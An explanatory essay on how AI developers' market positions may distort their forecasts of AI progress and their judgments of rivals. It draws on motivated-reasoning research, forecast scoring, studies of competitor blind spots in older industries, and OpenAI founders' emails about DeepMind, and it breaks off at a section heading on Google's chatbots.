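# How a developer's position distorts its judgments of AI risk, capability and rivals

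## What it means for a company's position to distort its judgment

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and much of what the public hears about how fast AI is improving and how dangerous it may become comes from the people who run them. These people see models, test results and plans that nobody else sees. They also have products to sell, investors to satisfy, public promises to keep and beliefs about what kind of company they work for, and any of these can distort their judgment without their noticing.

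In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Later that year the average member of a large expert panel expected only 23% of the panel to say, in December 2030, that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and squeezes years of research into days or weeks. Both forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). (The 23% predicts a vote and is not a probability. The institute reworded its report after readers noticed that it had run the two together.)

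A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its leaders and employees are insiders, and everyone else is an outsider. A developer's position is its market standing, its past commitments and its view of what kind of organization it is. A distortion is the part of a person's judgment that would change if the developer's position were different but the evidence were the same.

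### Four explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is private information. Insiders may expect more because they use models before the public does and see internal test results as they come in.

Selection could produce the same gap. People who already believe that AI will soon transform the world are more likely to apply to a frontier developer, stay there and speak for it. The company as a whole can then lean toward that view without anyone having changed their mind.

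Alternatively, the position may have shaped the belief. Someone might join the company with moderate views about the speed of AI progress, then come to believe it is fast after years of working with colleagues who expect fast progress, holding shares that would gain value from it, and meeting deadlines that assume it.

The last possibility is strategic misstatement, in which an insider says something she doesn't believe, perhaps to attract investors or keep a regulator calm. Strictly speaking, her judgment isn't distorted, but an outsider who has only her words to go on may not be able to tell strategic misstatement from distorted judgment.

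The four can occur together in one person, and people in the field cite several of them at once. In interviews for Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers attributed the difference between company and university views to first-hand experience, the hiring of "deep believers" and incentives to over-promise.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. It compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would give about 20. So the industry professionals on the panel forecast much like everyone else, and the outliers were a few chief executives speaking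 in public. That would fit chief executives misstating their beliefs, or something peculiar to the kind of person who ends up running such a company. The evidence is weak, though, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia, and the results for the whole industry group could easily hide a real difference among those 20.

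There is also some evidence that private information is not the main reason insiders and outsiders disagree. If it were, one might expect them to disagree about what today's systems can do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology interview show, into separate premises, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human survival. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, but the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and an optimist about the risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently, agreed about the present state of the technology.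 They disagreed about how fast capability would arrive and whether the world could recover from a failure.

This is only weak evidence against the private-information explanation. An insider who has watched several generations of models improve may use that knowledge in a forecast without stating it as a fact. And, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons people give on a podcast may not be their actual reasons.

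### Evidence that would separate the four

A company's internal emails and memos are the best check on misstatement. If they match its public claims, its leaders probably mean what they say, whatever led them to believe it. If they don't, misstatement becomes the most likely explanation. But internal statements have an audience too. In August 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff not to worry if Anthropic reached the stock market first, adding "We are running our own race". Anthropic had just passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Friar may well have believed what she said, but she would have had reason to say it to a nervous workforce even if she didn't.

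Changes in people's views when they join or leave a company help distinguish the effect of position from selection, private information and misstatement. If selection were the whole explanation, a recruit's forecasts would be the same a year before the job and a year into it. Private information and position would each change those forecasts after she joins, but their effects should differ after she leaves. She still remembers what she saw, so a belief based on inside knowledge should last at least until that knowledge is out of date, while a belief sustained by her position should start to weaken. If she had been misstating her views, what she says should change abruptly as soon as she is free to speak. However, people often leave because their views have changed, in which case the departure is a result of the new belief and not evidence about its cause.

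An experiment can get around that problem by randomly assigning people to play the seller or the buyer and giving both the same file to read. Neither selection nor private information can then explain a difference in what they conclude. Nobody can do this with the leadership of a real AI company. Such experiments can show that a role can distort belief, and roughly how, but we can only guess at the size of the effect on a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake.

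Scoring forecasts is the most direct way to test the value of insiders' private information, because real knowledge ought to produce better predictions. If insiders forecast no better than informed outsiders, either their extra information adds little or something else is cancelling out its benefit. If an insider's errors favor the company year after year, selection and position are both possible explanations, and the only way to tell them apart is to look at forecasts the person made before taking the job. Insiders also partly control the events they predict, which makes their scores harder to interpret. A chief executive who forecasts a product release by June, for example, can order the product shipped in June.

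### Motivated reasoning

The usual explanation for how a company's position distorts its judgment is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. A person with a directional goal searches her memory for facts and rules that support the answer she wants. She doesn't realize that she would have recalled different facts if she had wanted a different answer, so she believes she has been objective, which psychologists call an "illusion of objectivity".

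According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they welcome, but whether they *must* believe one they don't. Nearly any claim has something in its favor and nearly any evidence has a flaw, so people can usually find a reason to believe what they like and not to believe what they dislike.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested the idea on 44 Cornell undergraduates. Each student took a questionnaire and learned that he or she scored high or low in emotional volatility. The experimenters then told each student, at random, that scientists suspected either high scorers or low scorers of dying early. The students had to test the rule that everyone of the suspected type had died early. They saw four cards, each representing a person, with a personality type on one side and an early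 or late death on the other, and had to choose which two to turn over. The correct choices are the card showing the suspected type and the card showing a late death, because only those two people could break the rule, but most people overlook the late-death card.

Of the students whose own type the rule threatened, 46% answered correctly, compared with 10% of the other students. A second study, in which the rule was an unflattering stereotype, found a difference in the same direction.

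The students with a stake reasoned better because wanting a claim to be false made them look for a case that would disprove it. A result from 44 students is limited evidence about AI companies, but it suggests that a developer may examine a rival's safety claims more rigorously than its own, even when the same staff with the same skills assess both.

Kunda argued that motivated reasoning has limits, because people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. When the evidence is strong, they often accept unpleasant conclusions. A developer should therefore find it much harder to fool itself about whether a model passed a clear-cut test than about what the model's successor will do in three years. Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people showed less bias if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify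 their judgments to others, but not if they were told afterward.

The oldest objection to this idea, which critics raised in the 1970s, is that a person can reach a self-serving conclusion simply because her earlier beliefs make it plausible, not because she wants it to be true. A researcher who joined a company because she expected bigger models to keep improving will read an ambiguous result as progress, and given what she believes, that reading is reasonable. Random assignment answers this objection in the laboratory, since the Cornell students had no earlier beliefs about the volatile monks and rabbis on the cards, but outside the laboratory it still largely holds.

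### Calibration and the Brier score

Judging a forecaster takes a record of many forecasts. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is wrong one time in 20 when she predicts sun. Her record justifies 95% confidence in her next sunny forecast, however sure she feels.

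The Brier score puts a number on the errors. Take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For a single forecast of 90%:

- the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- the event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who does worse than that would have done better to shrug.

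The Brier score squares each error, which removes its sign, and the sign matters a great deal for studying distortion. Suppose five out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event an 80% chance scores 0.34, and so does one who gave each a 20% chance, even though the first expected far too much and the second far too little. The average of probability minus outcome shows the direction of the error, since it is +0.3 for the first forecaster and −0.3 for the second.

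Most public statements by insiders give no probability, and many are too vague to score. For example, "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would have to be defined much more precisely before anyone could judge it right or wrong.

### The companies in late 2026

The frontier developers are in different positions, which makes it easier to study how position affects judgment. Anthropic sells its Claude models, largely to businesses. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It runs no advertising, and it owes at least $269 billion for computing power to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Its shares began trading on November 19 after a sale that raised $81.3 billion,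 the largest on record (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

OpenAI, which was still private, had led Anthropic in revenue until the second quarter of 2026 but then fell behind. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of its revenue came from business customers, that its programming tool Codex was driving much of the growth, and that the company expected to be ready to list in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, adds that OpenAI was trying to close a funding round of about $30 billion before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

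The other three are part of larger businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its own models. Alphabet and Meta are both publicly traded and make most of their money from advertising, so neither depends on selling models the way Anthropic does. Google is also Anthropic's rival, supplier and reseller. xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June.

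### Which way a distortion points

A company's interest in selling its product can push its claims in opposite directions, so that interest alone doesn't show that the company is exaggerating. A developer courting investors gains if people think its models are powerful, while a developer worried about regulation or lawsuits gains if people think they are tame, and most developers are in both situations. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Different readers will see this as a company advertising the power of its product, lawyers protecting it from future shareholders, or a company saying what it thinks.

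A charge of bias has no content if every possible statement counts as proof of it. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about risk, argued in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that anyone who claims a person believes something because it is useful must show the mechanism at work. Otherwise, the claim rests only on the belief being useful.

Anyone who claims that a company's position distorts its judgment has to say beforehand which conclusion the position favors, and then find people with similar evidence and a different position who conclude otherwise. A distorted judgment may still be correct, as it was for the Cornell students who had a reason to look harder. OpenAI's loss of the revenue lead doesn't isolate the effect of position, even though many of the same people judged Anthropic before and after it. The loss was also evidence about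 Anthropic, so an honest observer with no stake would have changed her mind about the company that summer too.

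## Why established firms misjudge their rivals

Since the 1980s, management researchers have studied how companies judge their competitors, often in industries old enough that the outcomes are known. A central idea in this work is the competitor blind spot, a regular failure to consider what rivals know, can do or will decide. It differs from an occasional misjudgment because it recurs, even among capable managers with money at stake.

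Managers first decide which companies are rivals. Then they find out what those companies are doing, form an idea of why some of them succeed, and predict what they will do next. An early mistake affects the later steps, because managers don't study a company or predict its moves if they haven't identified it as a rival.

### Deciding who is a rival

Economists count two companies as competitors if a price change by one alters demand for the other's product while the other's price stays the same. Cattani, Porac and Thomas (2017), in *Categories and competition*, trace this test to the economist Robert Triffin in 1940. They explain that products are substitutes to different degrees, so someone still has to decide how much switching makes two companies competitors.

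A firm can have a lot of money at stake in how its market is defined. In a 1953 antitrust case, DuPont had 75% of cellophane sales but a much smaller share of all flexible packaging. The courts accepted packaging as the relevant market because evidence showed that customers would switch to other wrappings if DuPont raised its price any further. Critics replied that every monopolist raises its price until any further increase would drive customers away, so the evidence was equally consistent with a monopoly.

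DuPont wanted a long list of rivals so that it would look less like a monopolist, but managers with no court to convince often name very few. Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller (1989), in *Competitive Groups as Cognitive Communities*, studied 17 makers of expensive knitwear, most in Scotland and many in the small town of Hawick. Over six months they interviewed top managers at about 35% of the companies, or roughly six, and compared the interviews with industry data.

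The managers described their business as making top-quality cashmere pullovers and cardigans for the richest 2% to 5% of people in any country. When researchers asked about competition, the managers talked mainly about each other. One managing director, who considered the Italian and Asian industries different from his own, said "there is not a lot of competition." Another divided the textile trade into types and subtypes, and placed his company in a category with only four or five others, all Scottish. Yet the 17 companies together accounted for about 3% of the European knitwear trade, and Italian producers sold three and a half times as much as all British producers combined.

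When the researchers pressed them, the managers acknowledged that they had more competitors than they had listed. One who had named only firms in Hawick conceded that in a way he competed with every textile company, because "everybody is trying to sell clothes, or a lifestyle". He knew this but didn't consider it when he thought about his competition.

A short list of rivals can be reasonable, since no manager can follow hundreds of companies. The Hawick study also covered only about six firms in a close-knit trade, so it doesn't show that most industries work this way. Some of the managing directors lived within walking distance of each other, which is one reason the researchers chose the town. In *Competitive blind spots in an institutional field*, Ng, Westgren and Sonka (2009) argue that people in the same industry may see the competition differently, so the agreement in Hawick may be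 unusual.

### What managers see of their rivals

The knitwear makers had done almost no systematic market research. They relied on their sales agents abroad, hired designers, their own visits to shops and trade fairs, and local talk. Porac and colleagues noticed that this network filtered out most of the bad news. The companies picked agents whose other lines suited a classic image, and those agents supplied shops that sold classic clothes to customers who already liked them. Customers who had given up Scottish cardigans for Italian fashion no longer visited those shops, so the companies in Hawick didn't hear from them.

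Each of these choices made sense. A small company can't afford its own sales force in Tokyo, and an agent who sells classic shoes is a sensible choice to sell classic sweaters. But together the choices meant that managers checked their view of the market against people who shared it.

Two decades later, the same three researchers revisited the case in a second article, *Competitive Groups as Cognitive Communities* (Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller, 2011). They recalled that managers were proud of how flexibly they filled small orders. But the factories were full of half-finished stock, and the retailers who placed those orders told the researchers that they had to bargain hard to get garments on time. The managers could have learned this by asking the retailers. The researchers published these observations only after the industry had declined, so hindsight may have influenced their memories.

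Managers also know far more about their own company than about its rivals, which distorts comparisons even if nobody filters the news. Radzevick and Moore (2008), in *Myopic biases in competitions*, found that people judge their chances of winning mainly by their own side's strengths and pay too little attention to the opponent's, because they know more about their own side.

### Explaining a rival's success

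When a rival did well, Hawick's managers usually explained its success in a way that left them with nothing to learn. The Italian clothing company Benetton had built a very successful system for producing and distributing knitwear, but insiders told the researchers "it's a different business, we don't do that sort of thing". One managing director said that a manufacturer in Hong Kong had copied his company's sweaters "stitch for stitch". He called this a bit of a threat, then added that the copies had missed some of the details. The managers credited the Italians with a flair for fashion that Scottish companies lacked, which may have been true but also gave them a reason not to try to match it.

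*Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) explains how people can underrate their rivals without any wish to flatter themselves, although the error looks like motivated reasoning. Someone who is unsure how well a person did will guess somewhere between the evidence and what she expected. The less she knows, the closer her guess stays to her expectation, and she knows less about other people than about herself.

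Suppose everyone expects an average score of 5 out of 10 on a quiz. The quiz turns out to be easy, and everyone scores 9. A player who gives 75% weight to the evidence about herself and 50% weight to the evidence about others will make these estimates:

- her own score: 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8
- everyone else's score: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7

On an easy quiz, she underestimates her own score but still believes she is ahead. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, the same weights lead her to estimate 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she believes she is behind. These numbers are invented, but experiments find the same pattern. Psychologists call the belief that one is better than others overplacement, and it is most common on easy tasks.

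Companies may therefore underrate their rivals most at tasks any competent company can do. A manager who knows her firm can deliver on time may not realize how many others can too.

### Predicting what rivals will do

Zajac and Bazerman (1991), in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis*, argued that decision makers have particular trouble with rivals' decisions when those decisions depend on what other companies do. They offered this as an explanation for why industries build too much capacity, new businesses fail, and buyers overpay for other companies, all of which are common and expensive. Their article is theoretical, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

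Overcapacity is the simplest case. If demand grows enough to fill one new factory and four companies each build one in response, three will be surplus. Cain and colleagues mention the telecommunications companies that laid far more optical cable in the late 1990s than demand could justify. Perhaps each failed to allow for how much the others could lay. But companies sometimes keep spare capacity on purpose, to meet peaks in demand or to threaten a newcomer with a price war, so an idle factory doesn't prove that a company misjudged its rivals.

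William Samuelson and Max Bazerman devised a bidding problem in the 1980s that shows how a buyer can overpay. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owner, with every value equally likely. Only the owner knows the value. The company would be worth 50% more to the buyer, and the owner will accept any bid that at least matches its value to them. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 a share on average to the owner, and so $75 to the buyer, and they bid between those two figures.

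The owner accepts a bid of $60 only if the company is worth $60 a share or less. In those cases it is worth $30 on average, or $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses an average of $15 a share. If the owner accepts a bid of *b*, the company is worth an average of 1.5 × *b*/2 = 0.75*b* to the buyer, who loses a quarter of the price, so the best bid is zero. People get this wrong because they don't consider what they could infer from the owner's acceptance.

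Real acquirers can investigate before they buy, and they may overpay for other reasons, such as a chief executive's wish to run a larger company. The problem shows only that intelligent people can ignore the other side's knowledge even when the instructions describe it.

Overestimating the threat from a rival can also hurt a company, because cutting prices to prepare for an attack that nobody had planned may provoke one.

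### Entering a crowded market

Most experiments on business failure study how people decide whether to enter a market. The best-known is Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10, so the entrants' combined earnings fell to zero when there were five more entrants than places.

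In some rounds of Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, chance decided who won, and in others skill at puzzles or trivia did. More players entered when skill decided, expecting to make money themselves even though they expected the other entrants to lose it. This increase in entry was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. They seem to have forgotten that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this error reference group neglect.

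Entrepreneurs similarly rate their own chances above those of businesses like theirs. When Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg interviewed nearly 3,000 of them in 1988, 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave a similar business odds that high.

Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, compared founders, professionals who had considered founding a company but decided against it, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on how competent they thought they were and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that too many people entered in the experiment when the industry looked easy, and too few when it looked hard.

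People may misjudge their rivals even when they think about them. Cain and colleagues had 160 people take an easy quiz and a hard one, then choose which to compete on for a cash prize. Competitors got lottery tickets according to rank, so only relative performance mattered. Two thirds (107) chose the easy quiz, even though participants had correctly predicted that it would attract more competitors. Those who chose it could expect to win $2.52 on average, against $5.09 for those who chose the hard quiz, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch.

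A second experiment with 160 people added the option of staying out and required half of them to estimate everyone's scores and choices before choosing for themselves. Estimating first made almost no difference, as 65% of this group entered the easy contest compared with 64% of the rest. So people's main error was underestimating the competition rather than forgetting it. If the same is true of companies, telling managers to "consider the competition" will do little good unless they also get better information about it.

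Some researchers doubt that overconfidence is the main reason for excess entry. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* reports an experiment in which overconfidence increased entry only when skill decided the outcome. People also entered these contests because they liked uncertain odds when the result depended on their own skill, regardless of how confident they were. *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry* (2022) objects to treating entrepreneurs as persistently mistaken and analyzes their decisions as broadly rational given their position. A small chance of a very large payoff can justify a venture that will probably fail. But this can't explain the quiz results, because the prizes were fixed and known to everyone.

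These experiments are about newcomers. An established company has different information and more to lose, so its mistakes need separate evidence.

### The incumbent-blindness thesis

According to the incumbent-blindness thesis, leading companies lose to newcomers because their managers fail to recognize the threat in time. People usually associate this thesis with *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) by Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen, although his argument was more specific.

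Christensen described a leading company that keeps improving its product for its best customers. A newcomer offers something worse by those customers' standards, but cheaper, smaller or simpler, and sells it to people the leader doesn't much care about. The leader's managers ask their best customers about the new product, hear that they don't want it, and invest elsewhere. Both products keep improving until the leader's is better than most people need and the newcomer's is good enough. Customers switch, and by then the newcomer is too far ahead for the leader to catch.

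His main example was the hard disk drive. In the mid-1980s Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, built working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. Its marketers showed them to desktop manufacturers, who wanted more storage and had no use for a smaller drive, and Seagate shelved the project. A start-up called Conner Peripherals then sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. Seagate's engineers had understood the technology, but its managers, like those in Hawick, misjudged the demand because they had asked their existing customers.

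In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked how well the theory fits Christensen's own evidence. They consulted 79 industry experts about 77 cases from his books. For each case they asked whether the established companies had been steadily improving their products, whether those improvements had exceeded customers' needs, whether the companies had been able to respond but failed to, and whether the new product then caused their decline. Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions.

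In many of the other cases, managers may have seen the threat but been unable to do much about it. King and Baatartogtokh point to old obligations that newcomers didn't share, changes in the scale a business needed to be profitable, and the large number of companies competing to replace the leader. If twenty companies have a reasonable chance of leading the next generation of a product, the current leader will probably lose its place even if its managers make no mistakes.

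The 9% figure is a strict test of blindness. Whether a product had outgrown its customers' needs doesn't depend on what managers saw, so a case could fail that condition and still involve a serious blind spot. The experts also knew how the events had turned out. Still, the result shows that a leader's fall is not enough to infer blindness.

Christensen's choice of cases creates another problem. His books are mostly about newcomers that succeeded, and most newcomers fail. A manager who dismissed every start-up would usually be right, but books like his would mostly record her mistakes. To tell whether she had a blind spot, one would need to know how likely she thought each start-up was to succeed, including the ones that failed.

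### When delay is rational

An established company may hold back a new product because it would take sales from the old one, an effect called cannibalization. Christensen thought this was a poor excuse in the case of disk drives, since the 3.5-inch drive first sold in portable computers, where Seagate had few sales to lose. He argued that because Seagate waited until the small drives were good enough for desktops, its new drives did take sales from its older ones.

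In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami measured how much cannibalization mattered, using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. He estimated how readily buyers substituted new 3.5-inch drives for old 5.25-inch ones, and from that how much profit a maker of old drives would lose by launching new ones. He used these estimates in a model where each company considers what its rivals will do when it decides when to launch.

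Established makers had a strong reason to launch the new drive early and discourage newcomers, and Igami estimated that innovation cost them substantially less than it cost newcomers. These advantages could have made up for the sales the new drive would take from their old ones, but established makers were still slower to adopt it. This cannibalization explained at least 57% of the gap. Their lower estimated costs also count against the common idea that old companies are simply bad at new things.

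### What remains for a cognitive explanation

By Igami's estimate, other causes explain at most 43% of the gap. These may include blind spots, but also differences in financing or management, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

On the other hand, part of the 57% could come from companies misjudging their rivals. Whether a company should protect its old product depends on whether a rival is about to make it obsolete. Suppose a company earns $60 million from an old drive and could earn $80 million from a new one, which would cost $25 million to launch and end sales of the old drive.

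- If no rival launches, the company gains 80 − 60 = $20 million before the launch cost, so it should wait.
- If a rival launches, the old drive will earn only $10 million, and each company can earn $40 million from the new one. Launching gains 40 − 10 = $30 million before the launch cost, so the company should go ahead.

If the rival launches with probability *p*, the expected gain is 20 + 10*p*, which exceeds the cost only if *p* is above 50%. A manager who estimates *p* at 20% when the right figure is 80% will wait. Her arithmetic will be correct and her decision will look like a rational response to cannibalization, but she will have waited because she underestimated the chance of a rival launch. Igami's model can't detect this error because it assumes that companies predict each other's behavior correctly.

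The experiments are the best evidence that people misjudge competitors even when accuracy pays, because the players lost money by misjudging them and had no old product to protect. But the players were mostly answering quiz questions for small sums. Evidence about established companies comes largely from case histories. At Polaroid, managers still expected to make their money from film after the company's engineers had built digital cameras. At Nokia, middle managers were afraid to give senior managers bad news. In these histories, managers' beliefs are hard to separate from their incentives.

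Employment in the knitwear industry around Hawick fell by more than 40% between 1981 and 1998 and kept falling, and several of its famous companies closed or passed to foreign owners. In 2011, Porac and colleagues doubted that the problem had been mainly one of perception, such as the managers' short list of rivals. The companies believed that they made the world's best cashmere, so they had bought machines suited to that kind of garment. Because the machines were expensive to replace, the companies had good reason to keep promoting both the garments and the belief. The researchers thought the industry would have adapted more easily if its managers had merely lacked imagination.

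The blind spot and the incentive therefore reinforced each other. Owning the wrong machines gave managers little reason to look for the Italian threat, and even a manager who understood it would still have owned those machines.

### What to expect from a leader and a challenger

A market leader's managers probably judge their closest competitors fairly well, because they watch them constantly and often know them personally. They are more likely to misjudge companies that sell a different product to different people, because they can attribute those companies' success to being in another business. They also hear mainly from customers who have stayed. Since a leader has good reasons to move slowly too, the best place to look for misjudgment is a market where a new product wouldn't take sales from its existing ones. If the leader is slow there as well, misjudgment becomes a more likely explanation,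 though it could also lack money or skill.

A challenger can't easily overlook the leader, but it may underestimate the other challengers, who have seen the same opportunity and think just as highly of themselves. This error should be worst where the work looks easy. Where it looks hard, most people underrate themselves and stay out, and the few who enter do so because they believe, sometimes correctly, that they are better than the rest.

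If these errors come from a company's position, they should change when its position does. A challenger that overtakes the leader has a product to protect and satisfied customers to listen to, so within a few years its managers should begin to make a leader's mistakes. If they instead keep misjudging the same rivals in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they brought with them.

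## What AI developers believed about each other, and what happened

AI developers have been judging each other for only about ten years, but several of their judgments can already be compared with what happened. If a company's position distorts its view of rivals, leaders might underrate followers because they see little reason to study them. Challengers might overrate leaders because they see the leaders' successes but not their internal problems, and because a frightening rival helps challengers raise money and recruit.

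### OpenAI's founders on DeepMind, 2015 to 2018

In 2015 Google had the strongest position in AI research. It owned the London laboratory DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, and had a second group called Google Brain. In May Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In December they started OpenAI with Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever.

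The founders' private emails are public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published a selection in its own defense in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. More became public during the trial in spring 2026, when *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to release newly admitted exhibits every afternoon. Both sides were arguing about who had wanted OpenAI to make money, so they had no reason to choose emails that fairly represented what the founders thought about DeepMind.

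The founders took DeepMind very seriously from the start. On December 11, 2015, Altman told the others he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits the next day to try to kill the project, and he proposed raising everyone's pay, according to Business Insider. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", as The Decoder reported. In another 2016 email, which Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes, he wrote that they were "playing the Super Bowl and we are playing the Puppy Bowl". (The Puppy Bowl is a television show in which puppies play on a miniature football field.)

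In February 2016 Musk also estimated DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind", apparently meaning something like human-level AI, within two or three years. He thought the chance might not exceed 50% but probably exceeded 10%. DeepMind didn't do it, but failure was the likelier outcome even at a 40% chance, so it is weak evidence about whether the estimate was good. In the same email he wrote that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Someone who follows that rule will overrate rivals on purpose, as a precaution, so his errors are better evidence of how he weighs risks than of what he failed to notice.

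Sutskever explained why his view of Google changed. In February 2016 he thought good ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers. By June 2017 he had noticed that researchers could put 100 times as much hardware into a single experiment, where previously a big cluster had only let them run more experiments at once. He wrote that a university laboratory could once compete with Google, but that this was ending. In July he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. Outsiders can't check the Google figure, but Sutskever had worked at Google Brain. He doesn't seem to have been looking for a reason to be afraid, since he was reasoning from a real change in the technology.

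He was less careful about what AI would soon achieve. The same July email predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

By January 2018 OpenAI's founders disagreed about how it compared with Google. Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that the field had produced only two major demonstrations of working systems in five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota. By that count OpenAI was level with DeepMind. A colleague had sent round a chart about papers at a leading AI conference. Brockman said that OpenAI didn't encourage people to write papers, and he would expect it to lead the field in papers accepted per person submitting.

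He may have been right about both. But he had picked the two measures on which OpenAI did best, as someone would if he were asking whether he *could* believe that OpenAI was keeping up.

Musk had a stake in the opposite conclusion, because he ran the carmaker Tesla and wanted OpenAI to become part of it. In early February he endorsed that plan, writing that Tesla was the only path that could hope to "hold a candle to Google". He thought even that path had a small chance, but OpenAI quoted him in an earlier post about the dispute as saying "It just isn't zero". He left OpenAI later that month. On December 26 he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Demis. (OpenAI's copy blacks out the name, but Tech Emails, an index of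 the trial documents, gives it.) He compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin. He said Blue Origin was hopelessly behind his own SpaceX and that Bezos's ego kept Bezos from seeing it.

Four years after Musk put OpenAI's chances against Google at 0%, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google was trying to catch up. His forecast arguably can't be scored, because it applied only if nothing changed, and in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Musk was wrong to make the stronger claim that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". Microsoft invested about $3 billion in the three and a half years before ChatGPT, which is less than $1 billion a year.

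Musk had plenty of news about OpenAI. Nine days before the 0% email, Altman had told him that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, that work on language was going fast, and that he hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" the next year. But Altman listed these alongside robot hands and software agents playing laser tag, and nobody could be sure which work would pay off. This uncertainty, which everyone shared, is a simple explanation for much of the error.

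Musk gave Tesla a small chance of rivaling Google and OpenAI none, though he had much the same evidence about both. The difference favored the company he controlled, and OpenAI, not Tesla, went on to rival Google. This is the best sign in the emails that Musk's position affected his judgment. But it explains only why he rated Tesla above OpenAI, not his alarm about Google, which he already felt in 2016, when he was funding OpenAI and had no merger with Tesla to promote.

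The founders counted Google's processors and researchers and assumed that it would use them to win. They paid less attention to what Google would decide to do with its lead, which turned out to matter a great deal. Zajac and Bazerman had warned about this kind of oversight in 1991.

### Google's chatbots before and after ChatGPT

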